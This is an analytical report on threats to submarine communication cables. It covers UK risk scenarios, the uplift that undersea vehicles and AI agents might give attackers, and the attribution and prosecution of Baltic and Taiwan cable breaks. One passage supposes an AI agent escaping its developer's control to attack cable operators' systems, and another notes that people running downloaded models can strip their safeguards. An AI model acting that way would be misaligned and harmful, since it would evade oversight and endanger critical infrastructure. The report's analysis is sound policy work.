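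In the Cabinet Office's National Risk Register scenario *Total loss of transatlantic telecommunications cables*, damage over several hours disables all the transatlantic cables connecting the UK. This considerably disrupts the internet and essential services that use data providers abroad, including finance, and possibly disrupts payments and supply chains. The internet starts to recover within hours as networks reroute traffic, but repairs take at least several months. The cable industry cannot meet the demand for repairs, so the government and operators have to agree on which to do first.

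Recovery within hours depends on spare capacity elsewhere, especially on the links to Europe. The scenario includes some effect on European networks but not damage to them.

The UK government publishes a single score that averages several attacks on infrastructure, so readers cannot tell how severe it thinks an attack on submarine cables would be. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists this group of attacks among the country's most significant risks. It also explains that the most severe consequences across seven areas, such as human welfare and the economy, drive each impact score. A risk could therefore score highly for its economic cost even if nobody died.

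The scenario's wording dates from 2023. Germond, a maritime security scholar at Lancaster University, quotes the same passage from the 2025 edition in written evidence. In another ministerial answer, *Telecommunications Cables*, Lloyd (2026) confirmed in February that the government was reviewing its assessment of the cable risk.

### The case for a global catastrophe

The *When digital systems fail* report, which the ITU wrote with the UN's disaster risk office and the Paris university Sciences Po, describes a large, escalating failure of digital systems as a plausible "digital pandemic". Its scenarios involve natural hazards, not attacks. To get from there to the claim that attacks on cables could cause a global catastrophe, someone would have to accept five premises:

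1. An attacker could disable enough cables at about the same time to leave several large regions short of capacity.
2. Rerouting and satellites could not make up the shortfall.
3. The shortfall would last longer than the workarounds that essential services have.
4. Food, power, health care or payments would then fail on a large scale in those regions.
5. The failures would spread and add up to millions of deaths or around $10 trillion in losses.

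History supports a weaker version of premise 1. Porcellacchia and colleagues report that American cable cutting in 1898 left Spain without any uncensored cable link to Cuba, and that British cutting in 1914 left Germany largely isolated from intercontinental communications throughout the First World War. A strong navy can therefore isolate an enemy for years, but there is no precedent for cutting off several regions at once in a network with hundreds of cables.

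The evidence for premise 2 is strong for islands but weak for continents. Satellites met at most an eighth of Tonga's needs, and they would meet a far smaller share of a larger economy's. But mainland countries have land links to their neighbours, and data that stay within a region do not need to cross an ocean. Even for the UK, the Joint Committee worried about overloaded routes rather than complete disconnection.

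There is better evidence on how long cable repairs take than on how long services would be disrupted. A cable could realistically be out for months after a large attack, especially in a war zone. However, premise 3 concerns only the data that essential services need, which may be a small part of normal traffic. Governments could give those services priority on the remaining capacity, but no public exercise has established how well that would work.

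For premise 4, the ITU describes a scenario in which several undersea cables fail where many systems converge. Banks in the region stop clearing payments after 48 hours, ports slow by 60%, and doctors lose access to patients' histories. Three weeks later, people still rely on radio and paper. The ITU says the numbers are illustrative and not predictions, so they are not evidence that services would fail in this way. The scenario does help identify which dependencies to check.

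The ITU argues more generally that people have lost the skills to work without digital systems. British witnesses were more optimistic about emergency services because ambulance crews and control rooms can go back to paper and radio. Neither the ITU nor the witnesses have tested their views over several weeks. The ITU's argument is plausible for payments and logistics but weaker for services that host their systems domestically.

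Premise 5 rests mostly on conjecture. The ITU reports that secondary effects cause up to 89% of digital disruptions from natural hazards, and that up to ten times as many people may suffer as are directly exposed to the hazard. The study behind those numbers covers storms and floods, which damage power lines and buildings directly. A cable fault on the seabed does no such damage, so there is no reason to expect the same multiplier.

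The ITU cites a 2013 Lloyd's of London estimate that an extreme solar storm would cost North America $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion, mainly through long power cuts that stop phones, data centres and much else at once. Losing cables would normally leave the electricity on, yet cable attacks would have to cost almost four times Lloyd's highest figure to reach $10 trillion. The comparison is not exact, because the storm would also affect other continents, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think losing cables alone could cause losses that large.

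The more credible danger is that cable attacks would make another catastrophe worse. In Tonga, the blackout slowed relief after a volcanic eruption, and an attack timed for a war or a pandemic could do the same. The harm would then include delayed aid, poor decisions and failed warnings, as well as the lost traffic. Published estimates do not separate that extra harm from the harm of the crisis itself. Tonga is the one modern case that came close to providing a measurement, but the effects of the blackout there are mixed with those of the eruption.

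## What autonomous systems change about the feasibility of attacks

An attacker would usually have to disable several submarine cables at about the same time to cause severe harm. Few actors, if any, could do that today. People who say that AI makes these cables more vulnerable usually mean that more actors will be able to do it, or that those who already can will be able to do more.

### Feasibility and uplift

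An attack is feasible for an actor who has the money, equipment, skill and access to carry it out with a reasonable chance of success. Feasibility depends on who is acting and what they want to achieve. Many people with a ship could break one cable in shallow water, and fishing crews do it by accident every week. Disabling many cables in the deep ocean within a few hours may not be feasible for anyone.

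Uplift is the ability that a tool gives an actor beyond what the actor already had. If *f*₀ is the actor's chance of reaching a goal without the tool and *f*₁ the chance with it, then

$$\text{uplift} = f_1 - f_0$$

A claim about the uplift from an autonomous system means little unless it specifies the attacker's goal and their chance of success without the system. If a group already has a 90% chance of causing a small disruption, the system can add at most ten percentage points. If the system raises the group's chance of causing a large disruption from 1% to 3%, the chance triples, but the uplift is only two points.

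Uplift is one part of expected harm, which for a single actor and a single kind of attack is

$$\text{expected harm} = a \times f \times h$$

The expected annual harm from an actor is *a* × *f* × *h*, where *a* is the chance that the actor attempts an attack in a given year, *f* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm if it does. If the actor never tries, expected harm is zero, however capable its tools are. With a 2% chance of an attempt, a 10% chance of success and $5 billion of damage, expected harm is $10 million a year. A tool that doubles the chance of success raises this to $20 million, and extra redundancy that halves the damage brings it back to $10 million.

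The three factors also affect one another. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* (Frazier, 2026) treats deterrence as a function of an attack's cost, its likelihood of success and the size of that success. A cheaper or more reliable attack is more tempting, so uplift can raise the chance of an attempt as well as the chance that it works.

### The argument that harm will rise

The case for concern about autonomous systems has three premises and a conclusion:

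1. Some actors want to disrupt cables but lack the means.
2. Autonomous systems give them the means.
3. Protection and repair improve more slowly than the means of attack.
4. Therefore, expected harm rises.

The conclusion gives a direction but no size. Expected harm could rise from a very low level and still be very low.

Officials and scholars have named several groups that might fit the first premise. HM Government told the British inquiry that criminals could target cables for theft or extortion, and terrorists or activists could try to disrupt the economy or create fear. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy thought new concerns might arise about terrorist or "extreme direct-action" organisations as autonomous vehicles become easier to buy. Germond, in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Basil Germond*, expects non-state groups to try to sabotage cables and points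 out that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have learned how much leverage they gain by disrupting shipping.

These are judgements about possible motives. None of the three gives an example of a group that tried to cut a cable and failed because it lacked the equipment. The Red Sea damage of 2024 is not an example either, since it was a by-product of a missile strike on a ship. Groups rarely publicise their failures, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against the premise. It does mean that the premise is inferred from what such groups have done to ships and buildings.

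Another part of the premise is that these actors lack the means, but whether they do depends on the depth of the water. HM Government says that damaging a cable takes relatively little expertise or money, particularly in shallower waters. John Aitken, a retired Royal Navy commodore, said in evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 19 May (*Undersea cables*, 2025) that many kinds of actor could affect cables in a shallow sea. But he said the deep Atlantic is "not accessible by non-state actors, frankly", because equipment for such depths takes so much money and research.

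The premise is therefore false for an actor content with a single break near the coast. It may be true for one who wants to reach deep water or damage several cables together, and an autonomous system could make much difference only for those goals.

### Undersea vehicles and the cost of an attack

*Cable Risk and Resilience in the Age of Uncrewed Undersea Vehicles (UUVs)* (Rossiter, 2024, *Marine Policy*) examines what fast-improving UUVs offer to both attackers and defenders of the cable network. Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation between European armies, calls progress in undersea technology a "double-edged sword" because it helps defenders but also lets hostile actors damage cables more effectively.

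Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, concentrates on what attackers gain. In Frazier's account, an attacker's cost has two parts, the expense of finding and breaking the cable and the expected punishment:

$$\text{cost} = \text{expense} + (\text{chance of being caught} \times \text{punishment})$$

Frazier predicts that autonomous vehicles will "decrease the costs of an attack". Citing Rossiter, Frazier writes that Iran appears to have developed UUVs designed to attack fixed targets and may already have made them available to the Houthis. Frazier also draws an analogy with aerial drones, which have made destruction much cheaper in land wars. Neither the example nor the analogy includes a price, so they support the prediction that costs will fall but don't show by how much.

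Three specialists gave similar but more qualified answers in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026). Peter Roberts, a defence scholar at the University of Exeter, said that an undersea force used to require decades of experience and highly trained mathematicians, but that much of the knowledge and electronics is now easy to obtain. Brett Phaneuf, who runs undersea technology companies in the United States and Britain, attributed the change to better materials, design and data processing. Aitken, who now works for the defence company Thales, agreed that the cost of entry had fallen. Phaneuf and Aitken have a commercial interest in undersea technology, but they also had the most doubts about what cheap vehicles can achieve.

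Aitken, Phaneuf and Roberts questioned what the money buys. Aitken said that the cost of entry has fallen but "the ability to impose cost may not" have grown. Phaneuf questioned the strategic value of such vehicles for small states. Roberts said that Houthi attempts at undersea activity had not worked well even close to home, and that countries that cannot combine their equipment into a working force are wasting their money.

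A vehicle is also only part of the cost of an operation. If vehicles make up a share *s* of the total and become *k* times cheaper, the operation costs

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

of what it did before. If vehicles are 30% of the total and their price falls to a tenth, the operation still costs 73% as much. The real shares are not public. According to Phaneuf, however, uncrewed vehicles still depend on surface ships or submarines to carry them, and they need engineers, technicians and programmers, who are in short supply. Phaneuf was describing the problems of Western navies, and a less experienced force would probably find them harder.

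### Access to deep water

The comparison with aerial drones is weakest on access. Aitken told the Joint Committee that he gets "nervous" when people expect undersea vehicles to do what aerial ones have done in Ukraine. The pilot of an aerial drone can watch its video and correct its course, but people on the surface lose most contact with an undersea vehicle once it dives.

Aitken and Phaneuf both treat power and communication as the central constraints, but only communication looks likely to become easier. Phaneuf said that more sophisticated software is reducing the need for it, because a vehicle that can make its own decisions needs fewer instructions. Batteries, however, are already close to their physical limits, and Phaneuf does not expect their energy density to double or triple. Better software does not remove this limit, and Aitken pointed out that a vehicle uses more power when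 it detects and classifies objects on board.

Ukraine has used uncrewed craft successfully in the Black Sea, but Aitken warned against applying lessons from there to the much larger and deeper Atlantic. Rough weather can also keep support ships from launching or recovering vehicles, and Aitken said the North Sea is rough most of the time.

The testimony suggests that UUVs now improve an actor's access most in small, shallow seas. Access was already easiest there, so UUVs add less than their technical progress would imply. The open ocean is still mostly the domain of large navies, and Phaneuf does not expect any undersea vehicle to match the endurance of a nuclear submarine in the near term.

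### Several cables at once

Autonomy could affect the scale of an attack more than its cost or reach. The Joint Committee reported that the time needed to travel and dive limits how much a crewed force can do, and quoted Aitken's view that destroying large numbers of cables simultaneously would be "extremely difficult". According to Kevin Rowlands, who heads the Royal Navy's Strategic Studies Centre but gave evidence in a private capacity, advances in autonomous vehicles might change this, particularly if cheap ones could make one-way trips.

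Others have repeated this remark in stronger terms. Frazier cites the committee's passage to support the claim that advances in autonomous vehicles may make attacks on several cables at once more likely. In the transcript of 12 May, also published as the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Undersea cables* (2025), Rowlands said that one-way uncrewed vehicles were "probably a way ahead for any adversary" in the future. Rowlands gave no odds in that answer and did not mention attacks on several cables at once.

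A week later, a committee member asked Aitken whether an attacker could succeed with a large number of cheap vehicles that had no need to communicate. Aitken replied that it was "still going to be really hard", because nobody could control the vehicles after they dived and the attacker would have to trust each one to find the right cable unaided. This objection is strong against the vehicles of 2025, but it would weaken if navigation software became reliable, which is more plausible than a much better battery.

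Naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal explained why large-scale attacks are currently difficult. Russia has few deep-diving submarines, and their crews are experienced officers trained in a programme modelled on that of cosmonauts. Losing even a handful of these submarines in a conflict would sharply reduce the odds of disrupting a large, redundant network. A force of replaceable autonomous vehicles would not have this weakness. Kaushal did not make this argument for autonomy, but it is the best reason to think that autonomy could add significantly to a major navy's capability, provided the vehicles work and the navy has enough ships to carry them.

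### What AI agents add

AI agents work through an operator's computer systems, not at sea, so they differ from undersea vehicles in cost, access, scale and the recovery that follows:

| | Undersea vehicles | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Vehicles, support ships and trained staff | Computing power and a capable model |
| Main limit on access | Depth, distance and power | How well operators secure their systems |
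| Main limit on scale | Each vehicle has to be built and carried to sea | Extra copies are cheap, but each operator's defences are different |
| Recovery | Usually needs a cable ship | Restoring software and equipment, usually with the cable intact |

HM Government treats cyberattacks on landing stations as a possible threat, alongside vandalism and sabotage, and says operators use cybersecurity measures and staff checks to reduce it. Germond expects more frequent cyberattacks over the next 10 to 15 years and thinks cyber weapons and uncrewed vessels will give hostile actors cheap means of disruption. Neither estimates how much AI would contribute to these threats.

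Skill in cyber operations generally does not translate directly into an ability to disrupt cables. An attacker would have to gain access to an operator's systems, interrupt service, and keep it down while staff worked to restore it. If each step had an even chance of success, the attack would succeed one time in eight. An AI agent that made access certain would raise that only to one in four. Uplift at one stage is therefore an unreliable guide to overall uplift.

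Attackers who would benefit from AI agents are already active. HM Government cites the 2024 annual review of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which identified Chinese cyber actors as a significant risk to critical infrastructure and described a growing threat from criminals. For a state agency with skilled staff, AI agents would mainly save labour. Criminals attack for profit and can attack many organisations, so cheaper attempts can increase the number of attacks even if no single attack becomes more likely to work. For example, if an attempt has a 1% chance of earning a $1 million ransom, its expected return is $10,000, which makes it a good investment at a cost of $5,000 but a bad one at $20,000.

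Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cover serious cyberattacks in theirs, so their staff also have to estimate uplift. Such safeguards work best while the developer controls the model, because people who download a model and run it on their own computers can often remove them.

Physical damage and cyberattacks could also reinforce each other. HM Government warned that after a hybrid attack, which combines the two, a compromised network could prevent operators from reconnecting and managing traffic even after a ship had repaired the cable. That would lengthen the outage without making the attack easier, so in the formula it raises *h* and leaves *f* unchanged. It is one of the few ways AI agents could plausibly make cable damage worse without progress in undersea vehicles.

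### Whether protection keeps pace

Much of the evidence that protection improves slowly concerns ships, cables and law. A repair ship can take up to five years to build, according to Frazier, and operators often need years to lay a new cable. The Joint Committee wants the government to update a legal framework that is 140 years old. Aitken described British monitoring as "not particularly joined up". Niels Markussen, a Danish officer who directs NATO's centre for the security of undersea infrastructure, said at the same session that he had to visit six offices in Copenhagen to find out what was happening after the Nord Stream gas pipelines were damaged in 2022.

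Germond argues that defence and deterrence cost more than sabotage in the grey zone. A defender has to watch a large area all the time, while an attacker can choose where and when to strike. Cheaper machines would not necessarily widen this gap, since defenders can buy them too. CSIS's *Protecting Subsea Cables* reports that new technology lets governments and companies monitor large areas of sea at reasonable cost, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Who Cut the Cable?* describes a joint project by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to build advanced UUVs for surveillance.

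The premise also depends on the means of attack improving quickly, which is less certain for undersea hardware than for software. If Phaneuf is right about batteries, progress at sea will be gradual for both attackers and defenders. A threat can also grow without doing more harm if networks gain separate routes at the same time.

The third premise is therefore strongest for repair, because the repair fleet is ageing, waits have lengthened, and software cannot build new ships. It is weaker for monitoring, where attackers and defenders can adopt new technology at about the same speed. For redundancy, its strength depends on the country, so the argument may hold for an island with one cable and fail for a country with dozens.

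### The sceptics on means and intent

Many people who work with cables doubt that autonomous systems change much. Alex Towers, director of policy at BT, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that he found it "hard to imagine" an attacker damaging much of the network. Towers conceded that cable companies had made weaker preparations for a co-ordinated attack, but he thought one "a very distant prospect", given a century of experience in protecting cables. Mick McGovern of Alcatel Submarine Networks told another session in June, published as the committee's *Undersea cables* (2025), that malicious damage was "pretty rare" and that damaging several cables would take a long time because they land in different places.

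Their doubts support two separate objections. The first is that ships have broken cables with anchors and nets for as long as there have been cables, so someone who wants a small disruption gains almost nothing from an autonomous vehicle. The second is that a large, simultaneous disruption would benefit more from new technology, but Aitken's testimony suggests it would still be very hard. Autonomous systems would therefore matter most between these extremes, for an actor who wants to damage a few cables in places that anchors and nets cannot reach.

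That middle ground could widen. Aitken told the Defence Committee that dragging an anchor was "a bit of a one-trick thing", because governments will eventually write laws that let them respond. Kaushal said that the merchant traffic that gives such ships cover tends to disappear once a war starts. If crude means become less useful, better ones offer more uplift by comparison. Total risk could still fall even as uplift grows, so uplift alone is not a good measure of danger.

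The other objection is that attacks are limited by intent. Phaneuf said of low-cost undersea weapons that "it is about will more than it is about technology at this point". Peter Jamieson, an industry expert who wrote to the Joint Committee in a personal capacity, saw no clear evidence of hostile intent behind the Baltic incidents and wanted the government to deal with fishing and anchors first. In the formula, this objection means that *a* is close to zero, in which case no amount of uplift matters.

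The Joint Committee accepted that intent was a key limit on the likelihood of extensive attacks, but not that it would remain one. It cited Russian military thinking, which includes threatening measured damage to an opponent's infrastructure to force it to back down in a crisis. It also cited reports of ships loitering over British infrastructure as evidence of preparation. A state can survey a cable to make a later attack possible without having decided to attack, so these reports support the committee's claim about capability better than its claim about intent.

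Ministers partly accepted the committee's view. Sir Chris Bryant, who had at first played down the danger, later wrote that he took the threat of a co-ordinated attack "extremely seriously". Pat McFadden, a senior cabinet minister, told the committee that the government could no longer rely on the assumptions of some years ago.

The committee has the better argument about how quickly intent can change. But its main example is Russia, which already has submarines that can reach deep cables, so the committee's case for preparing barely depends on autonomous systems. Someone could accept its warning about a crisis and still believe that AI has changed very little so far.

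### Three kinds of actor

The effect of autonomous systems depends most on whether an actor already has a capable undersea force. An AI system acting without human direction is a separate case, because it would be the attacker rather than the attacker's tool.

| | Major navy | Small state or armed group | AI system without human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means it already has | Specialised ships, submarines and crews | Crude means in shallow water | Software only |
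| Likely uplift in access | Small | Larger, mostly in small or shallow seas | Does not apply |
| Likely uplift in scale | Possibly significant, if vehicles become reliable | Small, for lack of ships and skilled staff | Does not apply |
| Main limit | Intent and the risk of war | Skill, support and money | Access to systems, and a reason to act |

Autonomous vehicles give a major navy little new access because it can already go almost anywhere. Rowlands said that Russia's deep-sea research directorate has over 50 vessels and can work at depths of about 6,000 metres. The Joint Committee considered China increasingly capable but less able to project power quickly into European waters, although Phaneuf told the Defence Committee that China's deep-sea programme was catching up very fast. Autonomous vehicles could relieve the shortage of specialised submarines and crews, but they would not remove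 the political limits. Kaushal pointed out that several attacks in quick succession would also be harder to deny than one.

Markussen thought the NATO allies had a great deal of combined capacity, but was not sure they had enough if Russia "really wanted to harm us" in a co-ordinated way. That judgement was about forces in 2025. Major navies therefore already pose a threat, and autonomous systems would add to it to the extent that they can replace scarce people and submarines.

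The same vehicle makes a larger relative difference to a small state or an armed group, which has much less capability to begin with. Roberts listed Iran, North Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia and the Philippines among the places experimenting with undersea technology, and Aitken noted how unusual it is for a non-state group such as the Houthis to attempt it at all. There is good evidence that the technology is spreading, but not of what effect this will have. Phaneuf expected low-cost systems to harass trade and raise costs, but did not think they would threaten Britain as a whole. That is less reassuring for a country that depends on one or two links, because an actor can harm it without a large-scale attack.

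A larger state could equip these groups to attack sooner than their own research could. Frazier's Iranian example is one such case, and Roberts suggested that Russia may now trade submarine expertise for weapons and labour, as it has traded missile technology. A group that receives equipment, training and support together avoids most of the obstacles that the sceptics describe. The supplier would then share in the decision to attack, and its intent would again become the main limit on attacks.

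Studies of cable security rarely discuss an AI system that acts without human direction. The Joint Committee's list of threat actors covers Russia, China and non-state groups, and Germond's covers states, their proxies, terrorists and criminals. Both treat autonomous technology as something that people use. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and tried to attack cables, it would need access to an operator's software, or to vehicles that someone else had built, launched and connected to a network. The published work on cables gives no basis for estimating how likely this is. The main obstacle to such an attack would be the same security measures that protect operators from human intruders.

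## Attributing cable damage

Attackers have more to fear when investigators can trace the damage to them, so attribution affects whether they attack. It involves three questions: who caused the damage, whether they did it deliberately, and whether investigators can prove this to a court or an ally. News coverage often treats these as one question, but investigators can answer one without being able to answer the others.

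ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, calls attribution the central challenge in protecting seabed infrastructure. Accidents, negligence and deliberate acts can all cause the same physical damage, and intent is hard to prove.

Attributing cable damage can mean identifying the ship that broke the cable or establishing whether anyone ashore told the captain to do it. Investigators may identify the ship within hours but never answer the second question. The proof they need depends on the audience. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, based on evidence the defence can challenge. A government can act on secret intelligence, and an ally may accept a judgement that it can check against its own sources.

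### Known ships, uncertain intent

In November 2024 the Chinese cargo ship *Yi Peng 3* broke a cable between Finland and Germany. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026) reports that the ship dragged its anchor for a day and a half, over more than 180 nautical miles (about 330 kilometres). European investigators boarded the ship, but the damage happened in international waters, so a Chinese board led the inquiry and Chinese officials were present when investigators questioned the crew. A Swedish investigation found no conclusive evidence of sabotage, according to Capacity's *UK faces ticking time bomb in subsea cable security, parliamentary report warns* (2025).

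The Swedish investigators' lack of conclusive evidence does not show that the damage was accidental. The people who could best explain the drag spoke in front of officials from the ship's home country, so the investigation would probably have been inconclusive whether or not the crew acted on purpose.

*Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) compares Taiwan's cases, which have ended in more varied ways. When the two main connections to Taiwan's Matsu islands failed in February 2023, the authorities linked both breaks to Chinese vessels, but no public evidence established that Beijing had ordered them. The captain of the *Hong Tai 58*, which cut a cable in February 2025, received a three-year prison sentence. Prosecutors decided in 2026 not to charge the captain of another ship, the *Hai Hong Gong 66*.

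In another case, described in The Standard's *Taiwan navy to protect sea cables if needed, defence minister says*, bad weather kept Taiwan's coast guard from boarding a ship that the government said had damaged a cable. The ship had a Hong Kong owner and was registered in both Cameroon and Tanzania. The government could not verify whether the damage was intentional, and the owner denied involvement.

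| Case | Who caused the damage | Was it deliberate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsu islands, February 2023 | Chinese vessels, according to Taiwan | Unproven in public | No public proof of an order from Beijing |
| *Yi Peng 3*, November 2024 | Known ship | No conclusive evidence | Inquiry under Chinese leadership |
| *Eagle S*, December 2024 | Known ship | Prosecutors did not allege it | Case back before a Finnish district court |
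| Ship with two registrations, early 2025 | Known ship, owner denies it | Unverified | No boarding |
| *Hong Tai 58*, February 2025 | Known ship | Prosecutors alleged it | Captain jailed for three years |
| *Fitburg*, December 2025 | Known ship | A court found that it was | Two crew members jailed, captain to appeal |
| *Hai Hong Gong 66* | Suspect ship | Unproven | No prosecution |

Identifying the ship was the easiest part of attribution in nearly every case. The *Hong Tai 58* conviction went further than most, but it concerned the captain's own conduct, and a court can jail a captain without deciding whether a government was behind the act. Under the customary rules of state responsibility, a government is responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and a drag mark on the seabed is not evidence that they did.

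The table also over-represents cases with an identifiable ship. Governments open investigations and journalists cover them when there is a vessel to suspect, so the public rarely hears about cases in which nobody found one.

### The evidence and what it can settle

Investigators usually start with the cable's equipment, which records when the signal failed and helps engineers locate the fault. Investigators then look for ships that passed the site at that time. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete.

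| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault location | Where and when the cable broke | Who was there |
| Ship-tracking broadcasts | Which ships were nearby, and their speed and course | Whether one of them touched the cable |
| Satellite images | Whether a ship was present, even if it was not broadcasting | What happened between two images |
| Acoustic sensing along fibres | When and where something struck or dragged near the cable | Whose equipment it was |
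| Survey of the seabed | The path of a dragged object | Why someone dragged it |
| A seized ship | The state of the anchor and its locks, the ship's records, the crew's accounts | Orders from people who were never aboard |

These sources of evidence are strongest together because each covers gaps in the others. A tracking record that shows a ship slowing down for no obvious reason is suggestive, and a scrape on the seabed along the same course makes the case much stronger. Missing tracking data can also be suspicious. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that suspect vessels around Taiwan have repeatedly switched off their transponders. Taiwan's recent reforms require every vessel in its territorial sea to keep its transponder on, so switching it off is now an offence that the authorities can act on without having to prove cable damage.

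The *Fitburg* case involved nearly all of these steps. The cargo ship left St Petersburg for Israel on 30 December 2025 and dragged an anchor chain along the floor of the Gulf of Finland the next morning. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), a Finnish news report on the verdict, sets out how the Helsinki District Court reasoned:

- The anchor was up when the ship left port, and its locking mechanism worked.
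- The drag mark on the seabed ran as far as the edge of Russian territorial waters.
- Someone must therefore have lowered the anchor after the ship left port and before it left those waters.
- The ship dragged the chain for about 130 kilometres and raised it only after the Finnish authorities had noticed and made contact.
- The captain and the boatswain, who was responsible for the anchor, must have known that it was down.

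The chain crossed nine telecommunications and power cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the telecommunications cables. The court concluded that the captain and the boatswain had aimed to do society as much damage as possible, and that only chance kept the damage small. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months.

Prosecutors did not allege that the captain had personally ordered the anchor down or that the boatswain had helped lower it. The court convicted them of knowingly carrying on, so it did not have to settle who lowered the anchor or whether anyone ashore had asked for it. In Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, pointed out that the judgment also barely discussed how the anchor had lost its flukes, the broad blades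 that dig into the seabed.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why people who look at the same facts can disagree about intent. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid E)}{P(\text{accident} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{accident})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(E \mid \text{accident})}$$

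Here *E* is the evidence, and "accident" includes negligence. The last fraction measures how much more likely the evidence is if someone broke the cable on purpose than if the break was an accident.

Suppose an investigator starts at odds of 1 to 99 that a fault was deliberate, because nearly all faults are accidents. A very long drag might be 20 times as likely in a deliberate case as in an accident, which moves the odds to 20 to 99, or a 17% chance that the act was deliberate. If a working anchor lock is also 30 times as likely in a deliberate case, the odds become 600 to 99, or 86%. A sceptic who starts at 1 to 999 and accepts the same evidence ends at 38%. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two facts are independent, but in real disputes people also reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they start from different odds. The Finnish coast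 guard could reasonably stop a ship at 17%, but no court should convict even at 86%.

A false statement from the crew is weak evidence of sabotage. In the *Eagle S* case, the crew told the Finnish authorities that both anchors were up when one was dragging. A saboteur would say that, but so would a careless officer afraid of blame. The lie suggests that the crew knew something was wrong, but it does little to distinguish sabotage from negligence.

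Martin (2026) reported in August, in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, that officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas had told reporters their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The *Fitburg* verdict followed ten weeks later. It is compatible with the officials' view, since a run of accidents can include one deliberate case, and a court can find that a captain acted on purpose without finding that Moscow gave the order. But the verdict makes it harder to treat the whole series as bad seamanship.

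### Why speed matters

Tracking records survive for years, but a ship that damages a cable can be about 440 kilometres away after a day at 10 knots, probably in another country's waters or in international waters. By then, its crew may have repaired or replaced the parts investigators most need to examine. The relevant information is also initially split between organisations. The cable company knows when and where the signal failed, the coast guard knows which ships were passing, and a navy may have heard something underwater. If the company waits a day to share what it knows, the coast guard has no reason to stop any ship during that time.

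Stopping a ship quickly also limits the damage. The Finnish authorities first contacted the *Eagle S* after it had broken one cable. It carried on for more than three hours and broke four more, and the Helsinki Court of Appeal noted that only the authorities' intervention saved other cables. A coastal state has a much narrower right to board a foreign ship outside its territorial sea. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, describes how Finnish officials dealt with this by urging the crew to bring the tanker into the territorial sea, where the armed forces and coast guard took control of it.

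A year later Finland seized the *Fitburg* on the day of the damage, according to the Reuters report in gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable Sabotage* (2026). Nuotio thought it clear that the authorities had learned from the *Eagle S* case. The early seizure gave investigators access to the anchor, the lock and the crew, which the *Yi Peng 3* investigators reached late or under Chinese supervision. The two cases may have ended differently as much because of this access as because of what the crews did.

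Fast sharing also helps innocent ships by letting investigators rule them out, which matters when several faults occur close together. The National Maritime Foundation's *Elements of a 'Legal Finish' for the Protection of Critical Underwater Infrastructure* (2026) counts six outages of Baltic cable systems in about a week around New Year 2026. The *Fitburg* verdict concerns damage to two cables, and the timing of the other outages is not evidence against any ship.

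### Which country may prosecute

A state can apply its own criminal law within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Taiwan could arrest the captain of the *Hong Tai 58* because the cable broke inside that limit. Most of a long cable lies further out, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea relies mainly on the flag state, the country where a ship is registered.

Article 113 of the convention requires every state to make it a crime for ships flying its flag, or people under its jurisdiction, to break a submarine cable beneath the high seas wilfully or through culpable negligence. Article 58 extends this duty to the exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Article 113 exempts people who damaged a cable only to save their lives or their ship, after taking the necessary precautions.

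States have adopted the rule unevenly. Some have never created the offence, and others still rely on telegraph-era laws, such as Britain's 140-year-old framework, which the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy wants replaced. Article 113 also does not oblige a state to investigate a particular case or hand over a suspect. A state that earns registry fees from foreign shipowners, and whose own people do not use the cable, has little reason to start an expensive prosecution.

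Under Article 97, only the flag state or the home country of the accused may prosecute after a collision or other "incident of navigation" on the high seas. The rule goes back to a 1926 collision between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship. An international court allowed Turkey to try the French officer, seafarers' groups objected, and later treaties reversed the result. The protection makes sense for accidents, because a crew that crosses many countries' waters shouldn't face a different criminal code in each one.

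The Finnish courts had to decide whether a dragged anchor is an incident of navigation. The tanker *Eagle S*, which flew the flag of the Cook Islands, broke a power cable and four telecommunications cables on 25 December 2024 after dragging its anchor for about 90 kilometres. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, alleging that they knew the anchor's winch was in poor repair and neglected their duties, but not that they meant to break the cables. In Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), the judges found that the anchor fell because its securing mechanism failed, and that negligence in running a ship is an incident of navigation. They dismissed the case because only the Cook Islands or the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could prosecute.

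Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, called the result "completely unreasonable" because a ship whose flag state did not care could go on breaking cables without consequences.

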